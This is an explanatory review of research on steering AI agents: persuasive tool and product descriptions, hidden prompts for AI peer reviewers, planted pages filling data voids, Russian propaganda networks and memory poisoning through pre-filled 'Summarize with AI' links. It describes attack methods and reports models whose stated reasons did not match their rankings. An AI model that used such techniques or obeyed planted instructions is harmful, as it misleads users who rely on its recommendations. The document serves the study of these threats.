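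Conventional marketing advice mostly failed. Bagga and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite listings in fifteen styles, and eleven of these did worse than the simple request. An advertising style lowered the listing by 1.2 to 2.3 places, depending on the ranking model. Two differences between the tests may explain why sales claims succeeded in Tang and colleagues' experiment. Tang and colleagues added a claim to a description and left the rest alone, while a complete rewrite can bury useful details. The ranking models in E-GEO also had to name any listings that looked misleading, which may have made them rank hype lower.

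The researchers then automated the search for a better style. A language model was given the effect of each set of rewriting instructions on the rankings, revised the instructions and tried again. This improved the results in 63 of 75 combinations of starting style and ranking model. The fifteen starting styles were very different, but the revised instructions became similar. They called for concrete attributes, a layout that is easy to scan, and words that a likely buyer would use. The best instructions raised a listing by an average of about 0.3 places. GPT-5 had produced a larger gain with the one-sentence request, so the choice of rewriting model mattered more than the optimisation.

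Bagga and colleagues also tested dishonest rewrites, using techniques such as fake reviews, invented awards and hidden commands. This time, they instructed the ranking models to demote and flag manipulative listings. GPT-5 and Claude flagged most of the attacks, and flagged listings tended to drop in the ranking. The other three models were more lenient. When an optimiser revised four sets of rewriting instructions to make listings rank well without being flagged, it moved toward careful, factual prose. One set began with extreme superlatives, and its flag rate fell from 100% to below 8%. Its effect under GPT-5 changed from a loss of 4.14 places to a gain of 0.52.

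Bagga and colleagues conclude from this that gains in rank reflect better content when such a defence is in place. The evidence shows only that obvious manipulation lowers a seller's rank. A low flag rate means that the ranking model detected no manipulation, and subtle manipulation would also go undetected. Volunteers rated 100 rewrites for faithfulness to the original listing, with an average score of 91 out of 100, but those rewrites came from an optimised prompt with no dishonest starting point. The experiment also changes one listing at a time, and much of the advantage might cancel out if every seller used the same methods.

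### How agents choose among tools

Agents often find tools in a registry, a directory in which each developer describes its own product. Each entry contains a name, a description and a list of the inputs the tool needs. If the registry is large, a search first narrows it to a few candidates. The agent's software puts the entries into the model's context along with the user's request, and the model names a tool and fills in its inputs. The model is normally not given the tool's code or any record of how well the tool works.

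A tool description may legitimately tell the model when to use the tool. This makes manipulation harder to define than in a shoe listing, which has no legitimate reason to instruct the model. A rule to ignore every instruction in a tool description would remove useful guidance along with the self-promotion.

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, an earlier version of the paper on unreliable tool preferences, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two tools that differed only in their descriptions. They tested each pair in both orders. A combination of edits led GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B to use the edited tool more than ten times as often as the original. The most effective single edit was a sentence saying that the tool was superior and urging its use. GPT-4.1 also favoured tools described as actively maintained, made by a famous developer or used by many people, while famous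 names and user numbers had little effect on Qwen.

The tenfold figure compares use of the edited tool with use of the other tool, not with the edited tool's own earlier use. When the two tools were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used each in about 47% of cases, averaged over both orders. After the most effective single edit, it correctly used the edited tool in 78.3% of cases, an increase of about two thirds, and the other in 10.5%, a drop of more than three quarters.

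Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*, automated the editing. They took ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and checking email addresses, with five real tools for each, so each tool would get 20% of requests in an even split. A language model rewrote one tool's name and description, then revised them based on how often the agent chose that tool in 100 requests, for up to ten rounds. For comparison, the researchers appended the same persuasive lines to a tool's description without testing them. They also tested a defence in which the agent's model first restated every description in neutral language. The table gives the average share of requests for which the agent chose the promoted tool.

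| Agent's model | Untouched | ToolTweak | Fixed persuasive lines | ToolTweak, neutral restatement | Fixed lines, neutral restatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20% | 82% | 69% | 49% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19% | 74% | 76% | 63% | 38% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 20% | 51% | 89% | 33% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 19% | 49% | 56% | 30% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 46% | 61% | 34% | 33% |
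| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 34% | 38% | 27% | 20% |

The often-quoted rise from about 20% to 81% is thus the result for the most susceptible model. It is also somewhat inflated, because it is the best of ten rounds, measured on the same requests that guided the search. An attacker who saw neither the requests nor the competing tools still reached around 60%, compared with around 80% for one who saw both.

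On five of the six models, the untested persuasive lines did better than ToolTweak's automated search. When a defence restated the tool descriptions neutrally, those lines lost most of their effect on most models. ToolTweak kept a larger advantage than the lines did on every model, though only barely on Qwen. One likely reason is that the defence left the tools' names unchanged. Sneh and colleagues found that names matter a great deal. Even two identical tools with names ending in "1" and "2" had very different rates of use.

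### Praise, specifications and order

Because these edits mix praise, facts and extra length, they don't show which part affects the model's choice. *Advertising to Agents* separates them in tests on two small models from 2026, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Praise that combined superlatives, claims of popularity, endorsements and promised results, with no checkable content, raised the share of trials in which the model chose a tool by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. On applications held back until the analysis was finalized, the increases were 35 and 31 points. Adding a checkable specification raised a tool's share no more than adding a single superlative did.

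Praise also sometimes led the models to choose a tool that could not do the job. Neither model chose a tool that lacked the necessary region or language, however much it was praised. But when a tool's numerical limit, such as its maximum file size, was too low for the task, praise raised nano's rate of choosing it from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. Mistakes were most common when the comparison was harder, such as when the request and the limit used different units. In the file-management task, nano chose the inadequate tool in 80% of trials with praise and 50% without.

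The order of the list also had a large effect. When the two entries were identical, both models chose the first about 72 percentage points more often than the second. Praise could outweigh this advantage for nano, which chose a praised tool in second place in 98% of trials and a plain tool in first place in 76%. For mini, praise and first place were about equally effective. In a less controlled test in the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the second entry more often. Whoever arranges the list, usually the registry or the agent's operator, can therefore influence the choice without changing any description.

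The paper mostly suggests changes to registries, such as giving capabilities and limits in structured fields, keeping sales text away from the agent, and randomising the order of tools. In trials involving numeric limits, nano chose the adequate tool 49% of the time when praise was present, and 88% of the time when it saw structured fields and no sales text. Telling the model that some tools came from commercial partners was much less effective, and clearly changed the behaviour of only one model in five. Tang and colleagues had more success with a warning that named the danger and told the model to put quality first. In their shopping task, it reduced GPT-4o's loss of accuracy under popularity claims from 19.5 to 8.5 points.

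Developers have little reason to stop adding praise voluntarily. *Advertising to Agents* calculates that each of two competing providers benefits from adding praise, whatever the other does, unless the praise is very expensive to write. If both add it, their shares return to their original levels, as in the dilemma that Nestaas and colleagues described for AI search. These results are provisional because independent raters had not yet confirmed that the praise contained no factual claims.

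### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Authors have already tried to influence scores this way. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that research papers from 14 academic institutions in eight countries contained hidden prompts for AI reviewers. Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* puts the number of papers at 17 and describes instructions in white text that asked for praise and no criticism. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) found one more paper and sorted the prompts into four types, ranging from a simple demand for a good review to a detailed framework for the evaluation.

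Some people defended the prompts as traps for reviewers who used AI against the rules. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts* rejects this defence because the prompts consistently served their authors. A trap only needs to leave a recognisable mark in the review, not produce a favourable verdict. The organisers of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, made the same distinction in a July 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025). They called hidden prompts intended to obtain a good review scientific misconduct, even though the conference forbade its reviewers to use language models. They compared using such prompts to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to accept one. They considered hidden prompts that only detect the use of AI acceptable.

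The following year, ICML's organisers themselves hid an instruction in every submitted PDF to detect reviews written with language models. It asked any language model to include two particular phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was below one in ten billion. They flagged 795 reviews this way, and then checked them by hand, from 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. The conference rejected 497 papers because a reviewer connected with each one had broken the agreement, not because the authors had hidden anything.

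This is unusually good evidence that hidden text works outside the lab. In hundreds of cases, an instruction in a document changed what a model wrote, and the person using the model submitted the result without noticing the instruction. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. But the instruction only asked for two harmless phrases, and a model that inserts those might still refuse to change a verdict.

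There is less evidence that hidden prompts change the verdicts of AI reviews. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on hidden prompts in peer review, summarises earlier experiments in which such prompts reliably changed the reviews' tone. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested several types of injection on a range of commercial models, mainly with 26 papers, and some of its attacks were not very effective. Finding a hidden prompt in a preprint doesn't establish that it ever reached an AI reviewer or raised a score.

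Visible text may be a bigger problem for AI reviewing than hidden instructions. In Tang and colleagues' paper-review task, a model had to pick out a well-reviewed paper from others that reviewers had narrowly rejected. Adding a prestigious affiliation to one of the weaker papers lowered accuracy by 10 to 38 points, and it did more harm than an outright instruction for all four models. Removing authors' names and affiliations, as many conferences already do for human reviewers, would block that cue but not boasts in the text itself. A claim that a paper's code was very popular lowered accuracy by 8 to 25.5 points.

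### Political choices

None of the experiments described here tests political steering. Their agents ranked products, selected tools and job applicants, and judged research papers. A campaign could use the same method wherever a voting assistant reads statements that candidates supply. Persuasive cues had the most effect in close contests and when a comparison took some work, and both conditions are common in politics. But models may be more cautious with political requests. In Pradhan and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet and Muse usually declined to reach a verdict on policy questions. A direct test would give a model the same candidate statements many times, add a claim of popularity or an endorsement to one statement, and measure how far that candidate's score or ranking moved.

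## Steering through web pages planted for agents to find

Anyone who can publish a web page can try to steer an agent that searches the web, even without a listing to edit. The page must compete with newspapers, review sites and encyclopedias for a place in the search results on a popular topic, but it may have no competition on a topic that almost nobody has written about. A search topic with so little reliable coverage that planted pages dominate the results is called a data void. The idea is older than AI agents, and Davidson and colleagues credit it to a 2019 paper by Golebiewski and Boyd.

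A data void can form around a village too small for reporters to visit, an event too recent for them to have checked, or a newly invented word. The invented word is the most convenient for a manipulator. Nothing in an agent's training explains it, so the agent searches and finds only pages published by the person who invented it. If there are several, they all agree. Someone searching by hand might notice how few of these pages there were or how odd the sites looked, but an agent's user may see only the agent's conclusion.

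Filling a data void takes little effort. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page about the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists. The page cited a championship that doesn't exist and ranked its author first. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the ranking. They almost certainly found the page by searching, since developers don't retrain their models overnight.

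The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* describes a commercial case in China, where chatbots were recommending a fake fitness tracker within hours, and some still did a day after the fraud was exposed. Chinese shopping sites openly sell tools for this kind of placement for roughly $520 to $4,765 per three months. One provider told state media that it had served more than 200 clients and guaranteed a top-three place on any AI platform, though its guarantee is weak evidence that the service works.

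Some agents rely on so few pages that planted text can reach them even on well-covered topics. Indicator's *How to poison AI research agents* describes work by Triedman, Zhang and Shmatikov with deep-research agents, which search the web at length and write a report. These agents often relied on the same handful of Reddit and Wikipedia pages for a whole topic, however the user worded the request. Adding as few as 13 words to one of those pages led agents to recommend products that don't exist.

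### A warning about an invented ingredient

Davidson and colleagues used an invented word to influence choices among real products. A seller states that its product does not contain some substance, such as "blizyester". The statement is true because blizyester doesn't exist. Other web pages link blizyester to serious harm. An agent that reads the listing looks up the unfamiliar word, finds the warnings, and ranks the one product declared free of it higher. The rival products don't contain blizyester either, but their listings don't mention it.

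This scheme gives the agent no instructions, so defences against prompt injection have none to detect. The researchers call it an "on-policy" attack because each step relies on behaviour that developers want from a model: accepting that there may be new things that weren't in its training data, being cautious about possible harm, and giving a clear recommendation. The listing also complies with the usual rules for sellers, which forbid false claims but not true ones aimed at an agent.

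To test the scheme, the researchers took real listings from four datasets of beauty products, supplements, job adverts and holiday rentals. For jobs and rentals, they replaced the invented substance with an invented contract clause or administrative provision. In each list of seven, the middle item carried the "does not contain" claim, and a matching run left the claim out. Each model completed 250 trials per dataset and condition, one for each combination of five invented terms, five versions of the warning and ten sets of listings. The eight main models were a flagship and a cheaper model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

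The researchers simulated a search tool that returned a fabricated warning, written to look like the abstract of an academic paper. They didn't put any pages on the real web, so the experiment measures how a model reacts after finding the warning, but not how easily a search engine would find it.

The table shows how often the item with the claim reached the top two, pooled across models. In the last column, the warning appeared in the user's own message, before the listings. A seller could hardly arrange that, but the researchers included it to find the upper limit of the effect.

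| Dataset | Claim alone | Claim, warning from search | Claim, warning in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 39% | 56% | 100% |
| Job adverts | 40% | 50% | 93% |
| Holiday rentals | 41% | 46% | 71% |
| Supplements | 23% | 35% | 99% |

For most models, the claim alone left an item close to its untouched rate, so the first column is a reasonable baseline. The warning from search raised the rate by 5 to 17 percentage points. When the simulated search returned nothing, items stayed near their untouched rates for most models, so the content of the warning caused the rise, not the act of searching.

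### Which models moved

The pooled figures combine models that the warning influenced strongly with models it hardly influenced. When the warning came from the search tool, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured the item with the claim in most datasets. GPT 5.4, GPT 5.4 mini, the two Grok models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite generally ranked it about as high as before, or lower. More reasoning did not protect the susceptible models. When Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked supplements, the effect was larger at high reasoning effort than at low.

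Some of the resistance came from models ignoring the claim. The researchers had a language model classify 50 explanations for each model and dataset. The two GPT models didn't mention the claim in 50% to 66% of their answers about products and 94% to 100% of those about jobs and rentals. When GPT 5.4 did mention the claim, it often treated it as clumsy writing, and one answer called it "confusing rather than reassuring". This defeated the attack, but a model that ignores unfamiliar safety claims may also ignore a real one.

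In rentals, five of the eight models misunderstood the claim in 18% to 36% of answers. They took the absence of the invented provisions as a bad sign because the names sounded like protections for tenants. A seller who chose a better name might have had more success.

The attack also depends on whether an agent looks up the invented term. In a separate test that recorded the searches models chose to make, Claude models looked up the term consistently in all four datasets. Each company's flagship searched significantly more often than its cheaper model, and greater reasoning effort generally increased searching. The models that the warning influenced most, Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among those that searched most often.

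Davidson and colleagues describe their search rates as lower bounds because they allowed each agent only one search, and an agent might have looked up the term in a later one. However, their prompt told agents to take whatever steps they needed to feel confident about the products and their ingredients. An ordinary shopping request does not include this instruction, so agents may search less often in practice.

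The overall effect of such a scheme is roughly

s × r × d,

where s is the probability that the agent searches for the term, r is the probability that the search returns a planted page, and d is the change in the item's top-2 rate once the agent has read it. For example, if s = 80%, r = 50% and d = 25 points, the scheme adds 10 points. The formula assumes that the claim does nothing without the warning, which was true for most models. The experiment provides estimates of s and d. It provides none of r, although an invented word should make r high because no other pages use it.

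### Stated reasons and actual rankings

Each model also explained its ranking, and most wrote as though the invented substance were real. The researchers checked these explanations against the rankings. If a model said the claim counted in an item's favour, they checked whether the item ranked higher than in the matching run. The 30% mismatch noted earlier comes from this comparison. Among 83 explanations that mentioned the substance neutrally, the item's rank had still changed about half the time.

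Some of this mismatch is probably due to chance, because each comparison used a single pair of runs. The explanations were also written for the user, so they may differ from any hidden reasoning a company's model produced.

When asked directly whether the warning was genuine, seven of the eight models called it fake in 98% to 100% of trials, but the same models almost never objected to it while ranking products. Claude Opus 4.8 objected most often, yet it identified the warning from search as manipulation in at most 10% of its explanations for any dataset. In one case it called the warning fabricated and still moved the product up.

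The beauty product listings contained full ingredient lists, so a model could check them for the invented ingredient. Claude Opus 4.8 did this in 60% of its answers. In one answer, it correctly noted that none of the seven products contained the ingredient, then gave extra credit to the only product whose listing mentioned its absence.

The direct question may have made the models seem better at spotting fake warnings than they are. It encouraged suspicion, and because every warning in the test was fake, a model that called everything fake would have scored perfectly.

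### Why agents can't simply distrust new terms

An obvious defence is to have the agent judge whether an unfamiliar term refers to anything real. Davidson and colleagues tested this by giving models only the names of invented and genuine terms and having them score each term's "realness". The genuine terms included food and cosmetic ingredients, employment laws and housing laws. Some had been known for decades, some first became public in 2023, and some appeared between February and September 2026, after the models' training data ended.

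The researchers report the results as AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen genuine term higher than a randomly chosen invented one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means the model always scores the genuine term higher, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Genuine terms compared with invented ones | Lowest AUC of the eight models | Highest AUC |
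|---|---|---|
| Known for decades | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| First public in 2023 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| First public in February to September 2026 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

Even the best model therefore ranked an invented term above a real new one in roughly three pairs out of ten. Any rule strict enough to reject most invented terms would also reject many real ingredients and laws. This would hurt sellers of new products, and an agent might ignore a real warning about a newly discovered hazard, the situation in which a search is most useful.

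The test gave models only a name, but an agent could also check whether independent sites confirm a warning. Davidson and colleagues think this would cost too much at scale. Checking also wouldn't settle every case, because a genuine discovery may have only one source in its first week.

### The Pravda network

The best-known political example is a Moscow-based network of websites called Pravda, or Portal Kombat. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network had about 150 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network collects its articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing its own. Few people read them. The Decoder cites traffic data showing that one Pravda site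 gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

This mismatch between output and readership made researchers suspect that the network's intended audience was machines. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, warned that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". People use the term both for getting pages into the text on which developers train future models and for getting chatbots to find those pages when they search. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, as saying that Pravda was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", which refers to the second route.

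In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers. That figure is now mostly of historical interest, because it covers older chatbots such as ChatGPT-4o and a small set of stories chosen for being false. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a polemical post on a security blog, also objects to the test itself. It says that NewsGuard admitted to Swiss reporters that it had worded its questions so that a chatbot only had to agree with a falsehood, and that NewsGuard declined to release the full list.

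Later tests found that chatbots repeated disinformation less often. In an audit summarised by UTS (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, researchers in Manchester and Bern asked four chatbots 13 questions. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites. *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), an appendix to the audit, lists no links to Pravda sites for NewsGuard's question about whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social.

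In August 2026, two NewsGuard researchers helped NPR test AI chatbots with 30 questions based on recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The chatbots did surprisingly well, but some of the AI summaries above search results were less reliable.

### Three measurements from 2026

In July 2026, the British think tank Demos published *GEO for Geopolitics*, a report by Miller, Perry and Devine on another Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, created the foundation, and the EU has sanctioned it. The report argues that states can use generative engine optimisation for propaganda.

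*AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) reports that of 3,000 answers from five models, 16.6% served the operation's purpose, and a further 30.9% discussed its claims without warning that the source was illegitimate. About 52% directly rebutted the claims, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. In one example, a Mistral model confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials were involved in mining cryptocurrency at state power stations, and used the foundation as its source.

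The Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit that rates websites for disinformation risk, deliberately tested two models on data voids, in this case topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media barely covered. For its report *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026), it collected 128 answers from each model about contested or false claims. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%.

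Claude and Mistral repeated claims about equally often, in 70% and 71% of answers, but Claude challenged them more. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60% and presented it as true in 28%, while Mistral flagged or contradicted it in 20% and presented it as true in 48%. Claude therefore presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers (0.70 × 0.28), and Mistral in about 34% (0.71 × 0.48).

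One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. This sensible answer still counts toward the 70%. Mistral answered the same question eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact.

In December, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) summarised a much larger study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Software generated 6,000 questions, some from Kremlin propaganda and some from ordinary news reports about Ukraine. Five leading models gave nearly 90,000 answers, about three per question from each model. Under 10% of answers to the questions drawn from propaganda agreed with the Kremlin's narrative, and the rate was lower for questions drawn from ordinary news.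 When models presented the Kremlin's view of events, they questioned it more than half the time.

| Source | Questions | What counts | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | Claims from one Russian operation | Serving the operation's purpose | 16.6% |
| GDI | Contested or false claims in data voids | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
| GDI | The same | Presenting the claim as true | About 20% (Claude), 34% (Mistral) |
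| Greene and Shapiro | Topics from Kremlin propaganda | Agreeing with the narrative | Under 10% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Ordinary news about Ukraine | Agreeing with the narrative | Lower still |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the gap disappears when repeating a claim is counted separately from endorsing it. GDI's 70% includes answers that repeat a claim to dispute it, while Greene and Shapiro separately measure agreement, uncorrected Kremlin perspectives and links to Kremlin sites. The best model in their study depended on the measure, which a single "propaganda rate" would have hidden. Gemini didn't cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with them.

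*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found that almost a fifth of answers from four chatbots cited sources attributed to the Russian state. This rate doesn't measure how often chatbots repeat false claims, because an answer can cite such a source to show what the Kremlin claims, or repeat a false claim without citing anyone. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched in a way that left no citations, so the researchers had to read the answers to find its sources.

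The choice of questions probably explains most of the remaining difference. GDI picked topics on which reliable coverage was missing. Greene and Shapiro's propaganda questions included whatever the Kremlin was promoting, and reputable outlets cover much of that. Suppose that 5% of questions fall into data voids, where models repeat a claim 70% of the time, and that they repeat claims in 3% of answers elsewhere. The overall rate is then

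0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 3% ≈ 6%.

A model could therefore do badly on GDI's questions and well on Greene and Shapiro's. Riddle, describing the research by Maristany de las Casas, reports that even among questions about the war, those about NATO or peace talks produced pro-Kremlin links far more often than those about Ukrainian refugees.

Greene and Shapiro attribute the high figures in earlier work mainly to a lack of scale. That explanation is only partly convincing, because a small sample makes an estimate less certain but not systematically too high. With 128 independent answers, a rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 8 points, too small to explain the gap between 70% and 10%. The number of distinct questions matters more. If GDI's researchers asked every question eight times, as they did with the Volnoye question, the 128 answers cover only 16 questions.

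Greene and Shapiro's other criticisms are stronger. In an earlier version of *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, they object that previous audits built their questions by opaque methods. Researchers who write a few questions by hand may choose the ones most likely to produce bad answers. This is a sound way to look for weaknesses, but the resulting percentage doesn't describe what most users see.

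Greene and Shapiro's low average could also hide serious failures at particular moments. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video had links to Russia and that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from it. Breaking news can create a short-lived data void, because a false story may spread before anyone has published a correction. A few hours of wrong answers would barely change an annual average but could matter a great deal during an election.

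### Planted pages and changed answers

Evidence that somebody planted pages doesn't show that the pages changed any answers. The Pravda network's size and tiny readership suggest an attempt to reach machines, but not that it succeeded. Signs of intent can also be weaker than they look. Miller reports that 98% of the foundation's pages that researchers checked allowed AI crawlers to extract unlimited text, but flyingpenguin points out that a common WordPress plugin applies this setting automatically. The same setting appears in the code of Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026), though nobody suspects Euronews of targeting chatbots.

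A model whose answer matches a planted page may instead have learned the claim in training, found it on an unrelated site, or followed a suggestion in the question. flyingpenguin criticises the Demos researchers for not testing whether their models got the claims from searching or from training. A link to the planted page in an answer indicates that the system found the page, but the model might have given the same answer without the page.

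Some tests don't concern steering. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) describes how Reporters Without Borders got chatbots to summarise and quote outlets that the EU has banned. This may matter for enforcing sanctions, but it isn't steering when users ask for Russian state media and receive it.

A chatbot's answer is much easier to trace to a planted page when the page invents a fact found nowhere else. If a chatbot names the winner of a hot-dog championship that never took place, the planted page is the only plausible source. Russian war propaganda is harder to trace because the same claims also appear on state television, on social media and in news reports that quote them. To measure the effect of planted pages, researchers have to ask the same question with and without those pages in the search results.

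GDI ran a small test of this kind on Claude, using a list of 191 sites to exclude. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other. A sample this small could miss a moderate effect, but agreement should have almost vanished if the excluded sites had been its only cause. Either other sites carried the same claims, or something besides the search results, such as the wording of the questions, led Claude to agree.

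## Steering through an assistant's saved memory

An assistant's saved memory is a set of short notes it keeps between conversations. Microsoft, which makes the assistant Copilot, says these notes cover the user's preferences, details of past projects and contacts, and standing instructions, such as always replying formally. Memory poisoning means getting an assistant to save an outsider's instruction as if it were the user's own preference. The saved instruction can affect answers long after the user has closed the page it came from, whereas a planted web page can affect an answer only if the agent finds the page while working on that question.

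### How a note gets in and comes back

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways that assistants write notes. In ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model decides to save something and calls a memory tool. In other systems, a separate program reads the conversation and decides what to keep. Either way, if the user shares a document, a sentence in it about the user can be mistaken for something the user said.

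In later conversations, some assistants show the model every saved note. Others search for notes that resemble the new request, or have a second model choose the relevant ones. *MEMORY Wins All* reports that OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's computer, includes the notes in the system prompt. A stranger's opinion saved in a note can therefore reach the model alongside the operator's standing instructions.

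A note saved during one conversation can affect a later one on a different subject. If someone asks for a summary of a blog post about passwords, the assistant may save a note that the blog's owner is an authority on security, and that note may affect its answer when the person asks months later which firewall to buy. The note's wording limits which conversations it affects, so a company remembered as a trusted source on finance can influence many more conversations than one remembered for its running shoes. When Pulipaka and colleagues planted notes about preferences and beliefs, a second model retrieved them in 90% to 95% of later conversations on related subjects and 3% to 8% of unrelated ones. When the researchers made sure that the assistant saw a note, the note influenced 42% to 85% of related conversations, depending on the model, and at most 6% of unrelated ones.

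### The "Summarize with AI" buttons

In February 2026, Microsoft described a commercial form of memory poisoning that it named AI Recommendation Poisoning. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its blog. The button links to the reader's own assistant, with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary of the page, as the reader expects, but also for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, it saves this claim alongside the reader's real preferences.

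The request reaches the model as the user's own message, not as text in a web page. *AI Recommendation Poisoning*, an article by Reflectiz, which sells website monitoring, points out that the method therefore bypasses defences that look for instructions in retrieved pages. Both companies describe links whose requests run as soon as the reader clicks, so the reader has no chance to check them first.

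Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were legitimate businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. Some prompts included complete marketing copy for the assistant to save.

The researchers traced the trend to ready-made marketing tools. They named the software package CiteMET and, according to Search Engine Journal, the link generator AI Share URL Creator. Both go back to a marketer, Yesilyurt (2025), who promoted the method as "SEO for AI memory" in *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*. The post offers a free link generator and a website plugin. It suggests that shops start before Black Friday, so that customers' assistants already have the brand in memory when the sales begin. Its only evidence that the method works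 is screenshots, and it doesn't compare the results with those of similar pages without the buttons.

Reflectiz found more examples on live websites. One company that sells consent-management software had buttons that sent assistants an instruction to treat its blog as a source of expertise, without asking the reader. A security company invited readers of its competitor comparisons to ask an AI instead of taking the company's word, then had the AI save the company's website as a trusted source. Reflectiz says most pre-filled links are harmless. It classes a leading question about a product as aggressive marketing, because it affects one answer, and a hidden request to save something as poisoning, because it affects later answers.

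Microsoft counted the prompts but didn't report how many people clicked or how many memories or recommendations changed. Its example of a saved note comes from a demonstration with a fictional website, and its story of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical. Microsoft says that the prompts' effectiveness varied by assistant and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The figure of 31 companies is probably too low, because it covers only links in email and many of these buttons are on web pages.

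### How often planting works and how long notes last

Later experiments measured some of what Microsoft did not, though none tested the buttons. Pulipaka and colleagues refined the wording of requests through repeated trials, then hid them in documents that a user shared with an assistant. When the model wrote its own notes, GPT-5.5 saved the planted preference or belief in 99.8% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. When a separate program wrote the notes, the rates were 75% and 13.6%. The researchers also took 25 attacks that had worked in the lab and tried them on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 succeeded on each. This confirms that real products were vulnerable, but a plain marketing request might succeed more or less often.

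In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) studied how long planted notes last. They tested five memory systems by giving agents sequences of up to 60 tasks, in areas such as banking and travel, and planting one instruction during the first task. They measured the share of later tasks in which the agent carried out the instruction. In four systems, this share was lower after 30 tasks than in the first ten. In the fifth, Letta, it stayed at about 15%, probably because Letta always keeps a core set of notes in the model's context.

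Real users' saved memories are rarely empty. When Yang and colleagues started with about 50 ordinary conversations in memory, agents followed the planted instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. But with the most susceptible system, the agent still followed it at least once in 45% of runs. Reflectiz's claim that the effect lasts indefinitely is therefore too strong, at least for memories that fill up with other notes. However, the researchers tested unwanted actions rather than brand choices, and they measured time in tasks, not weeks.

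### How far notes shift brand and political answers

*MEMORY Wins All* measured the effect on recommendations and opinions. An agent read posts on a simulated social network, saved some of them, and later answered direct questions about the same subjects. The table shows how often the answers favoured the planted side, with the six smaller models averaged.

| Subject | GPT-5.5, clean memory | GPT-5.5, planted notes | Smaller models, clean memory | Smaller models, planted notes |
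|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two brands | 39% | 98% | 22% | 100% |
| Celebrity rumours | 49% | 82% | 35% | 99% |
| US policy issues | 32% | 94% | 9% | 93% |
| Choice between two candidates | 48% | 91% | 6% | 100% |

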